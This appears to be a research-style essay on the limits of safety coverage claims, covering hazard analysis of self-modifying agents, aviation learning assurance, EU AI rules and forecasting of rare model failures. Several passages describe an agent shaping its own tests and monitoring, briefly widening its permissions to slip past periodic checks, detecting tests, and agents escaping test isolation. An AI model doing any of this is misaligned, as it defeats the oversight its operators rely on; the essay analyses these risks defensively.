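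The team also has to know which 20 links can change. An agent that starts a second agent creates a controller that wasn't in the diagram. A catch-all entry, such as "the agent makes a change that nobody has reviewed", would give engineers a reason to block the change, but it wouldn't help them work out what harm the change could do.

A gate can enforce the review. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes software that lets an agent propose new rules for its own instructions. Each rule stays provisional until replays or trials support it and show that results on previously evaluated cases are no worse. The underlying model stays the same, and engineers can reverse the changes. This is a sensible design, but a rule that improves results on recorded cases could still cause harm in a case nobody has recorded.

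### Whether engineers must know the changes in advance

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended STPA to systems that reconfigure themselves in use. They divide such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which monitors and adjusts it. Most earlier methods assumed that the managing part made its changes correctly. Diemert and Weber also analyse its mistakes, and sort its changes into four types.

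| Type | What the system can change | How engineers know it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only things that don't affect safety | The change doesn't touch a safety function |
| I | It picks from a fixed set of options | They have shown beforehand that every option is safe in all conditions |
| II | It picks from a fixed set of options | They have shown when each option is safe, and the system checks those conditions before switching |
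| III | It may generate options that nobody has listed or shown to be safe | The system assesses each option in use and needs a fail-safe |

Types I and II therefore require engineers to know the possible changes in advance, but Type III doesn't. One Type III example is an underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and sensors. Diemert and Weber found 45 unsafe control actions for it and wrote 60 loss scenarios. They recorded only one or two scenarios per action because there are so many possible combinations. In one scenario, a sensor slows down, and the vehicle's model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong. The vehicle assesses a higher speed, accepts it and records bad data.

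Type III still assumes that engineers know which part assesses the options, which part applies them, and which settings it can change. In the basic diagram, the managing part reconfigures the managed part but does not change its own assessor. Engineers can add a higher controller that changes the managing part, but they have to include it in the diagram. A coding agent that edits its own evaluation criteria changes the assessor, which Type III relies on as a check.

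Eslami and Yu (2026) make a similar assumption in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They define agency as authority to change parts of the control system while it runs. Their five levels range from a fixed controller to one that revises its own goals. At level 4, the agent can rewire the connections between components. But even at level 5, they treat the permitted kinds of controller, the library of tools and the governance constraints as fixed before deployment. They also warn that changes that are stable separately can interact, which is another reason not to rely on questions about one link at a time.

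Diemert and Weber applied their method to three systems, all described on paper. They didn't test whether it finds more hazards than ordinary STPA or whether different analysts would get the same results. Their method works only at the design stage and for one common architecture. A coding agent built around a language model doesn't obviously have that architecture.

### Forbidding changes and detecting them

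A company can instead try to keep the original diagram accurate. Carlucci and colleagues derive constraints for doing this from the hazards they identify. The agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, and people should maintain the tests and monitoring independently of the agent. If the agent influences any tests or monitoring anyway, the company should detect this and stop using the affected ones until it has rebuilt them from independent sources. For example, the company could keep the permission settings, monitoring rules and stop command on machines that the agent can't write to.

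This is probably the best remedy, because the company only has to protect a few links rather than predict everything the agent might do. It still relies on a coverage claim, though a smaller one, because the company has to find every route to the protected settings, including an engineer who approves the agent's requests without reading them.

A ban is also harder to maintain when the company wants the agent to work on its infrastructure, and the agent can influence its own evaluation without breaking any rule. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a method for analysing how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause harm. In one pattern, the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate until they become the standard reviewers use to judge its new work. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests come to reflect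 it. In another, the company gradually loosens the policies that govern the developer, the agent, code review and monitoring, so all four weaken together.

FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues note that an agent deliberately evading the controls would violate this assumption. They also had to set aside FRAM's assumption that technology varies little in how it performs. STPA doesn't require an agent to cooperate, and their loss scenarios include false feedback and evasive action just before a shutdown. But an agent that chooses its own route could take one that the scenarios don't include.

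Detection has to be fast and hard to predict. Suppose the company compares the agent's permissions with the approved ones once an hour, and the agent widens its access for ten minutes before restoring it. The check has a one-in-six chance of catching this if the timing is random, and no chance if the agent can read the schedule and avoid the check. A log of every change, stored where the agent can't edit it, would record the change either way, but someone would still have to read it in time to respond.

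Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for managing changes, so that people review a system again after it changes. People can do this only if changes are infrequent. The Air Force team's STPA sessions for one aircraft lasted several days, so a similar team would fall further behind each week if an agent changed its controls daily. The company could let the agent switch only between structures that the team has already analysed, but the agent would then have a fixed list of structures, as in Types I and II.

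Barrett and colleagues say they haven't fully addressed AI systems that modify their own training or architecture, or systems with several agents. They leave open whether their framework can be applied to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. If people can't control such a system, no effective control structure exists for a team to draw. Barrett and colleagues think trying to draw one could still be worthwhile, because it might show designers that they shouldn't build the system. That is a reasonable use of STPA, but a team could also draw a structure that looks effective only because it leaves out the link the AI would use to change its own controls.

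## Whether complete and representative training data can support a safety claim

The Air Force team that analysed the XQ-58A treated its neural network as a black box and relied on the limits around it. A regulator approving a network for a certified aircraft usually wants evidence about the network as well. For conventional airborne software, this evidence links each requirement, such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet", to particular lines of code and to tests that run those lines. A reviewer can also work backward from the code to find any that serves no requirement.

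A network that finds runways in camera images can't be traced this way. It may have millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to "runway". But engineers chose the examples it learned from and can inspect them. Learning assurance therefore draws much of its evidence from the data. Engineers write requirements for the data, show that the data meet them, and then show that the trained model works well enough on inputs it wasn't trained on.

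### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the process in a concept paper (second issue, March 2024). Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's version is a W, because the team first trains and checks a model, then turns it into software for the aircraft and checks it again.

For a hypothetical system that helps pilots find the runway, the team starts by defining the ODD of the learned component. The ODD includes conditions such as weather and time of day, and camera properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. The team gives each parameter a range and a distribution, and notes which parameters depend on others. It also writes requirements for the data, including its accuracy, labels, origin, completeness and representativeness. Experts then review the list of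 parameters.

Next, the team collects, labels and cleans the images and splits them into three sets. The team trains the model on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions, and holds back the test set until the end. In safety-related uses, the test set must share no data with the other two.

Before training, the team chooses the type of model and commits to a numerical bound on how much worse it could do on new data. After training, the team runs the model on the test set. It also checks that different random starting weights don't lead to a very different model, and that the model handles noise and rare conditions. If the team changes the data or the training because of the results, it may need a new test set. Finally, the team freezes the model, converts it for the aircraft's computer and tests it again. EASA doesn't accept models that keep learning in service.

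EASA defines a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD for the intended application, and the data requirements specify what "sufficiently" means. A data set is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly in the inputs the system will receive. A year of approaches to Málaga would be representative of flying there, but would probably contain no snow. A set with 100,000 images of each kind of weather would be complete for weather, but would not be representative of any airport.

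### York, the car industry and the AI Act

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components. The SMIRK team used it for their emergency brake. AMLAS requires a team to specify the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of its data. Images from a camera mounted on a lorry cab, for example, might not be relevant to a system for a small car. Balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data contains, and these proportions needn't match those on the road.

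The car industry's equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 to complement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it recommends its guidelines for any safety-critical component that contains an AI model, especially if the risk comes directly from the model's behaviour. It defines a separate life cycle for data sets, from requirements to maintenance, and requires engineers to analyse how gaps in the data could lead to unsafe behaviour.

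Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk systems. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The European Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include the phrase "to the best extent possible", so a literal reading would have made a single wrong label unlawful. The final wording is more realistic, but a provider can comply with it and still have an incomplete data set.

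These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Act's requirements reach aircraft separately, through aviation rules, for which EASA has proposed detailed specifications. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its concept paper to cover reinforcement learning and systems with more autonomy. In the paper's 2024 issue, EASA expected to refine its data checks as the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE made progress on their joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

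### Comparing proportions

To check representativeness, a team compares the data with what it knows about real use. Suppose 70% of approaches happen by day, 20% at dusk and 10% at night. A set of 1,000 images, each from a different approach, has 740 by day, 190 at dusk and 70 at night. The chi-square test, one of the methods EASA suggests, adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

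40²/700 + 10²/200 + 30²/100 ≈ 11.8

A fair random sample would produce a mismatch this large only about three times in 1,000, so the team should look for the missing night approaches.

A set can pass this test for every parameter and still be unrepresentative. If 10% of the images are at night and 10% are in rain, both proportions may be correct even though no image shows rain at night. The test also becomes stricter as the set grows. With a million images, it would reject a set with 10.1% night images instead of 10%, although the difference hardly matters.

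Images have many features that aren't on any list of parameters. EASA points out that nobody can codify every possible background. One alternative is to train a second program to distinguish data in the intended domain from other data. It doesn't need labels for what the images show, so it can learn from many ordinary recordings and may detect differences that nobody has named.

### Counting cells

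To check completeness, a team can divide the ODD into cells and count the examples in each. With 12 parameters of five values each, there are 5¹² = 244,140,625 cells but only 1,650 pairs of values, because there are 66 ways to choose two parameters and 25 pairs of values for each choice. The last column of the table assumes that all values are equally common and unrelated.

| What the team counts | Number to cover | Average examples of each in a million images |
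|---|---|---|
| Single values | 60 | 200,000 |
| Pairs | 1,650 | 40,000 |
| Triples | 27,500 | 8,000 |
| Full combinations | 244,140,625 | 0.004 |

A million images can fill at most 0.41% of the cells, so a team that wants a high completeness score has to measure completeness against a smaller set.

As with test scenarios, covering every pair of values is enough only if no failure requires three or more values at once. Low sun, a wet runway and worn markings might be manageable alone or in pairs, but hide the runway when all three occur together. If each occurs in 1% of approaches, independently of the others, a million images will contain on average about 100 examples of each pair but only one of all three together, and there is a 37% chance that they will contain no example of all three.

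A safety claim based on training data must assume that the network learns to handle the conditions the data cover, an assumption that ordinary software tests don't need. If a flaw in a program depends only on a certain pair of settings, one test with that pair can expose it. But a network doesn't learn to handle low sun on a wet runway from one image, and even 100 images from the same airport may teach it to handle that combination only there.

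A full cell may also contain incorrect data. EASA uses "inlier" for a wrong value that falls inside the ODD, such as a temperature recorded in the wrong unit. If an image of an icy runway taken at 30 °F is recorded as 30 °C, it will be counted in a hot-weather cell.

### How much the research projects could guarantee

EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to meet these requirements. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with €1.475 million of EU funding and finished in May 2024. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* offers a grid for choosing between methods of checking data. The concept paper concludes from the project that teams have to assess completeness case by case with several methods and in most cases need extensive expert work and judgement, which leaves regulators without a standard score to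 demand.

EASA also ran two studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. The first, from 2020, looked at generalisation bounds, which limit the difference between a model's error rates in training and on new data. The second, which ended in May 2021, completed the examination of every step in the W-shaped process.

The classic bound uses a number called the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that a type of model could fit under every possible labelling, so it measures how easily the model could memorise its data. For VC dimension d and N training examples, the gap G between the two error rates satisfies

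G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

with probability at least 1 − δ. A simple classifier that draws a straight boundary through nine measurements has a VC dimension of 10. For a neural network, a million is modest, since the dimension tends to grow at least with the number of weights. At 95% confidence, the formula gives these results:

| VC dimension | Training examples | Largest gap, in percentage points |
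|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 8.9 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 83 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 23 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 8.7 |
| 1 million | 124 billion | 1.0 |

If the network in the second row makes errors on 1% of its training images, the bound guarantees only that it will make errors on less than 84% of new ones. Real networks usually do far better, but the formula can't show it. EASA concludes from the Daedalean work that such bounds are "often too large" for neural networks unless the team has an unreasonable amount of data, and it hopes for tighter ones.

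In the meantime, a team can get a much better bound from its test set. If it tests a finished model on n new, independent examples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √[ln(1/δ) / 2n], again with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is 1.2 percentage points, however large the network is. If the model made no errors on a million examples, the zero-event formula would put its true error rate below three in a million at the same confidence level.

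But a million video frames might come from only 1,000 landings, and counting landings instead gives a limit of 0.3%. Both kinds of bound also assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, so they apply in service only as far as the data are representative. EASA includes this assumption in its definition of generalisation.

In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first exclude learned components from the two highest assurance levels, which cover the most dangerous failures. It cited limited experience and missing methods. This decision seems right given the numbers, and it shows that the regulator was not yet willing to rely on the data argument at those levels.

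### From good data to a safe model

Even complete and representative training data leave a gap in the data argument, because a network can learn something other than what was intended that works equally well on the same images. If every runway in the set has approach lights, the network may learn to find the lights instead of the runway, and the count of cells will be the same in both cases.

A gap in the training data doesn't prove that a network will fail either. Networks often work on combinations that were not in their training data, which is the reason for using them. Checks on training data are therefore best at raising doubts. An empty cell for snow gives an engineer good reason to test in snow, but a full cell is weak evidence that the network can land in snow. Support for that claim has to come mostly from the test set.

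### Rare cases pull the two aims apart

A representative data set contains rare conditions in their real, small proportions, which may leave too few examples of each for the set to be complete. In one method that EASA lists for completeness, the team reduces the data to two or three dimensions, plots them, and expects the points to fill the plot evenly. If the points cluster, the team should remove some from the crowded areas or add examples elsewhere. But most real flying happens in ordinary weather, so the data should cluster there, and evening out the plot makes the set less representative.

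Suppose snow occurs on 1% of approaches, and the runway finder makes errors on 4% of snowy images and 0.1% of the others. A representative test set of 10,000 images contains about 100 with snow and perhaps four errors among them. The team could conclude only that the error rate in snow is probably between 1% and 10%. If half the images show snow, the team will see about 200 errors on those images and can narrow the range to 3.5%–4.6%. But the error rate for the whole set is then 2.05%, about 15 times the true rate in use.

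For a test set, weighting solves this problem. The team measures each condition separately and combines the results in their real proportions:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 4% ≈ 0.14%

Training is harder to fix in this way. A detector trained on many more obstacles than it will meet may report obstacles that aren't there, a fault like SMIRK's ghost braking. Teams can use an enriched set for training and a weighted one for testing, and Article 10 allows providers to meet its requirements with a combination of data sets. But EASA wants teams to consider both completeness and representativeness in each of the three sets, which is hard to do literally.

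Weighting works only for conditions whose frequency is known. The concept paper lists the lack of reliable information about these distributions as one of the main difficulties in assessing completeness. Teams can fill rare cells with synthetic images, but these include only what their makers knew about the simulated conditions, such as snow. EASA accepts synthetic images to some extent, though it prefers a test set of mostly real data.

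### The parameter nobody listed

The team's ODD might have no parameter for whether a runway is open. Airports mark closed runways with large white crosses, and a network trained without images of these crosses could guide a pilot to a closed runway, even with light, weather and altitude all within the listed ranges. Neither the count of cells nor the comparison of proportions would reveal the missing parameter.

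EASA defines a "novelty" as data that falls inside the ODD as described, but would fall outside it if the team had included at least one more parameter. This definition implies that a data set can meet its completeness requirement and still leave out something important. Whether the list of parameters is complete depends on the expert review at the start, which can miss parameters just as a hazard analysis can miss hazards.

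Defenders of learning assurance can reply that a random sample also contains unlisted conditions. If one approach in 5,000 is towards a closed runway, a random sample of 10,000 approaches has an 86% chance of including at least one. The network's mistake would then show up as an error, if whoever labelled the image noticed the crosses. This is a good argument, but it depends on how the team collected the data. If the team took data from convenient sources and adjusted the set until the 12 listed parameters matched, the argument would not apply, although the set might pass the same checks.

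The other reply is that data checks are only one of several safeguards. EASA also requires a system to monitor whether it is inside its ODD and to detect unusual inputs, and engineers have to analyse recorded data after approval. Where a team can't fully meet the data requirements, it has to reduce the remaining risk by other means. A program that looks for unfamiliar images might catch the crosses, though they cover only a small part of the image. If it does, the team can add the missing parameter to the ODD.

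### Text without a domain

Both of EASA's definitions refer to an intended application. A runway finder has one, and its designers can list the conditions it will operate in. A general-purpose language model is trained on web pages, books and code that people wrote for other purposes, and its users may ask it for almost anything. Developers can count how much of the text is in Portuguese or about chemistry, but they have no specification of how much there should be. Although the text may be fairly representative of the web, the model's inputs in use will be different. For example, people rarely publish the half-finished instructions and error messages that an AI agent receives.

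A company can avoid part of the problem by narrowing the application. An airline that uses a language model only to sort incident reports can list the types of report, the languages and the usual lengths. It can then draw a random sample of real reports, have experts sort them, and measure how often the model's sorting differs from theirs. With 10,000 reports, the test set gives the same bound of 1.2 points as for images. The airline doesn't need to know which web text the model was trained on to make this claim, but it should check that the text didn't include the test reports.

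The variety of web text probably helps the model with unusual reports, but only the test can show how much. The test result also applies only to sorting reports. If crews start asking the same model how to handle an engine warning, it will answer, but the 10,000 reports will provide almost no evidence about whether its answers are safe.

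## What coverage can mean for general-purpose AI

Suppose a company gives its office staff an AI agent that can browse the web, edit files, run commands and send email. They use it for budgets, software, travel bookings and whatever else comes up. An airline that uses a model only to sort incident reports can define what counts as an input or an error. Anyone who wants to make a coverage claim for the office agent has to find something that serves the same purpose as those definitions.

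| What the claim needs | Emergency brake | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Country roads, for SMIRK | No counterpart for tasks, though the company can list tools and permissions |
| List of losses | Injuries to pedestrians and occupants | Exists in part, and the company can extend it |
| Operational profile | Traffic data | The company could build one from logs, but it would keep changing |
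| Acceptance criterion | One unintended braking per 3 million km, in the invented example | Exists as limits on capability, not as a rate of harm |
| Bound on severity | Roughly, the people in and near the car | None, unless the company restricts the agent |

The operating domain is the hardest part of a coverage claim to specify. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, but the office agent's context is whatever the staff ask it to do next. Developers write specifications of which principles a model should follow and which requests it should refuse, but these don't describe the conditions in which anyone has shown that the model behaves that way.

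Losses are easier to list than unsafe scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues list six for a company that runs a coding agent, including the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure. They leave out harm to society because it belongs to a wider system than the company. A short list of broad losses can be nearly complete, but a tester still needs to know what each loss would look like in a log.

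The company could build an operational profile by sorting a few months of requests. The profile would go out of date as staff learned what the agent can do and gave it harder work. The company would also have to choose a unit, such as a step or a task. If each step has a one in 100,000 chance of an unwanted action, a 50-step task has a 0.05% chance of containing one, and a 10,000-step task has a 9.5% chance.

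Bounding the average loss from unfamiliar tasks requires a limit on severity as well as frequency. If 0.01% of tasks are of a kind nobody has seen, and the agent can't lose more than €100 in any task, the unfamiliar tasks cost at most one cent per task, averaged over all tasks. Without the €100 limit, the average loss could be any size, even if unfamiliar tasks were just as rare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition sets a minimum level of harm for attention and doesn't limit how severe the harm could be.

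### What the EU asks providers to look for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also draw up their own list of other risks under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). Almost any serious harm would fit under one of these headings, but "society as a whole" is too broad for an engineer to work out what to test.

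For each risk, signatories write an "appropriate" number of scenarios, run tests, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, either as a number or in a word such as "moderate". The tests must include open-ended ones "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours", which is the part of the process aimed most directly at unknown scenarios. An example framework for the Code by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a separate section on this work that covers exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and the integration of the findings. Open-ended tests can make unknown scenarios known, but a team that finds nothing can't easily say how much evidence of safety that provides, because nobody has defined the space it searched.

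The acceptance criteria also differ from a carmaker's. The European Commission asks for measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. A provider might show that its model can't yet plan a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. This can be good evidence that the model won't plan such an attack unaided, but it doesn't show how often the abilities the model does have will cause harm.

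CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the process as one that providers repeat until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks". The Code also requires providers to judge the "overall systemic risk", which could in principle include risks that nobody has identified, but it doesn't require them to estimate what share of risks their search has missed. The closest requirement is a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A provider whose earlier assessments had missed several serious problems would have a reason to widen the margin, though the Code doesn't specify by how much.

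A provider can skip independent external evaluation of a new model if that model counts as similarly safe to an older one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the provider must not know of any change that would materially raise the risk or foresee any materially different risk scenario. The last condition cannot rule out unknown scenarios, because nobody can foresee them. A gap in coverage can therefore carry over from one model to the next. The older model may itself have gone on sale before the Code existed, without ever going through the full process.

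The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code saw a similar weakness on the regulator's side. In a 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for tracking the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They asked for a foresight unit and for regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years.

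### What developers say about their own safety cases

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published frontier safety policies, a type of document METR first proposed in 2023. Each sets out how a company will keep the risks from its most advanced models acceptable and when it will test for them. Like the EU's four named risks, a list of risk domains helps a company decide where to look first. But the list doesn't establish how much could go wrong in total, so a company that has tested every domain on it still doesn't know what share of that total it has covered.

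OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further than most earlier proposals by asking for a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft manufacturers can draw on past analyses because each new aircraft resembles the last one, but AI developers have less of that continuity.

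The guidelines rely heavily on people and procedures. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Those responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, and the company would record where it had used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models.

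These rules are sensible and would help with hazards that nobody had listed, since an unacknowledged alert stops the run whatever triggered it. But they don't amount to a coverage claim, because several reviewers with the same information may all overlook the same thing, as independent teams of hazard analysts do.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A more ambitious approach uses tests in which a model never misbehaved to calculate how often it will misbehave in use. A test set typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to bridge part of that gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

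A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 99,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability, p. For a specific sentence, testers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence. So even if a thousand queries all get harmless answers, testers can tell which ones came closest to failing.

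The risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the few queries with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one query in n exceeds. To extrapolate it, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, says that for a broad class of distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high enough scores

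ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set, then read off Q(n) for a much larger n.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the values in the first two rows below. −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 16 to 12, as the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000. According to the formula, it will fall by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase.

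| n | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

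The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ones. This is an improvement, because underestimates are the dangerous errors. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

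Most of these results concern one exact sentence per substance. In a smaller trial with whole answers from another model, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when some query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of five percentage points. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

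### What the forecast holds fixed

Unlike a list of tested prompts, the forecast covers queries that nobody has written yet, but it assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they studied a change in the number of queries, not the kind. They note that adversaries may adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses. The forecast also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold if the model can detect tests.

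Even if the distribution stays the same, a small test can miss a separate cluster of queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 has an unusual format that always gets the dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including at least one such query, while a deployment of 90,000 has an 83% chance. If the test misses them, its ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to those scores will give the wrong forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the true tail. The same objection applies to extrapolating from near misses to crashes on the road.

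The evidence is also limited in range. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking this would be expensive, and in one application they found that the method tended to overestimate more as the forecasts got longer.

The method also requires someone to specify the behaviour to forecast. A forecast of how often a model will give instructions for making chlorine gas provides no information about an agent that deletes a backup, just as a test that counts unintended braking misses a car stranded in a live lane. The method can therefore support a claim about how often a known kind of failure will occur under familiar use, but not about how many other kinds of failure there are.

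### Adding up probabilities for loss of control

Another way to get a number is probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the steps towards a disaster, as the 1975 reactor study did. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the research organisation SaferAI has applied this method to criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. SaferAI had a good starting point because security specialists already share a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and have decades of records on how often they succeed.

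Carlucci and colleagues think the method doesn't work for loss of control. There is no agreed way to divide such an event into steps. No catastrophic case has occurred, so there is no past rate to start from. Tests of a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) are too immature to supply the missing numbers.

Suppose analysts divide a loss of control into four steps, and their high estimate of each step's probability is ten times their low one. Their high estimate for the whole sequence is then 10,000 times their low one. A clean record would do little to narrow that range. If companies had run powerful agents for three years without a catastrophe, they could conclude from the zero-event formula, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below one a year.

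The diagram is worth drawing because even a rough model can show which step matters most. Lewis and colleagues likewise found value in the reactor study while rejecting its precision. But the final number shouldn't be treated as residual risk, because it leaves out any route to disaster that nobody drew. General-purpose AI has no recognised risk-management standard that could settle how to make such estimates, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that it will need new standards.

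### What the test plans of 2026 left out

During 2026, AI agents that developers were testing reached real systems outside the test environment. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Isolating the agents was meant to prevent this, so the designers had presumably identified escape as a hazard, but they wrongly assumed that the isolation would hold. Similarly, Boeing had listed a battery fire as a hazard but trusted a test that seemed to rule out one of its causes.

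The plans also seem to have set the wrong boundary for the analysis. A capability test measures what a model could do if released, but here the test itself caused the damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written in August, accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities. Rules written around release can miss these risks. Under the European Commission's Code, post-market monitoring starts when a model goes on sale, although the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout the model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases that involve getting round oversight.

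Another episode was closer to an unknown scenario in the strict sense. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It attributes part of the problem to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take an unwanted action. A test suite of short tasks could have covered every subject the staff later asked about without testing how the model behaved over long tasks.

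These incidents show that the test plans had gaps, but not how large the gaps were. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI published six accounts of misbehaviour in September, said they weren't a complete record, and warned readers not to infer from them how often misbehaviour happens. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, although Reuters found that it had known about at least one. Outsiders can't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

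OpenAI has responded more by limiting and monitoring its models than by claiming better coverage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter isolation, network access and permissions. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company favoured training frontier models without live internet access and was monitoring all internal use that involves tools. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. This test is much harder than a checklist, but it finds only the ways out that today's models can find, so OpenAI will have to repeat it for each stronger model.

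### A claim small enough to support

All five places are easier to fill if the company gives up generality. For example, a hypothetical online shop might use an AI agent only to handle refund requests from a web form. The agent can read the order in question, refund up to €50 to the card that paid for it, or pass the request to an employee. It can't write its own messages to customers. Separate software that the agent can't change enforces these limits and stops all automatic refunds once they reach €5,000 in a day.

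The shop can now define its domain (refund requests on its own form), its main loss (refunds that its policy doesn't allow) and its profile (the requests it receives). It decides to accept at most one wrong refund per 1,000 requests. Staff then check a random sample of 3,000 real requests. If they find no wrong refunds, they can use the zero-event formula to claim with 95% confidence that the shop meets this limit, which keeps the expected loss below five cents per request.

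This claim avoids several of the problems that undermine broader ones. As with test miles, the sample includes mistakes whose causes nobody has identified. The shop can also repeat the check after an update, because at 1,000 requests a day it collects a new sample in three days, whereas a carmaker would need years. Jones and colleagues' method is also more plausible here, because the shop knows which behaviour to look for and last month's requests resemble next month's. They suggest using it for live monitoring, so the shop could watch for requests that come unusually close to triggering a wrong refund.

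Fraudsters can still defeat the statistical part by sharing a phrase that always produces a refund. But the cap limits the shop's losses to €5,000 a day, or €35,000 if it takes a week to notice. This limit is the strongest claim anyone can make about the agent's unknown failures, and it comes from the payment software, not from any test of the model.

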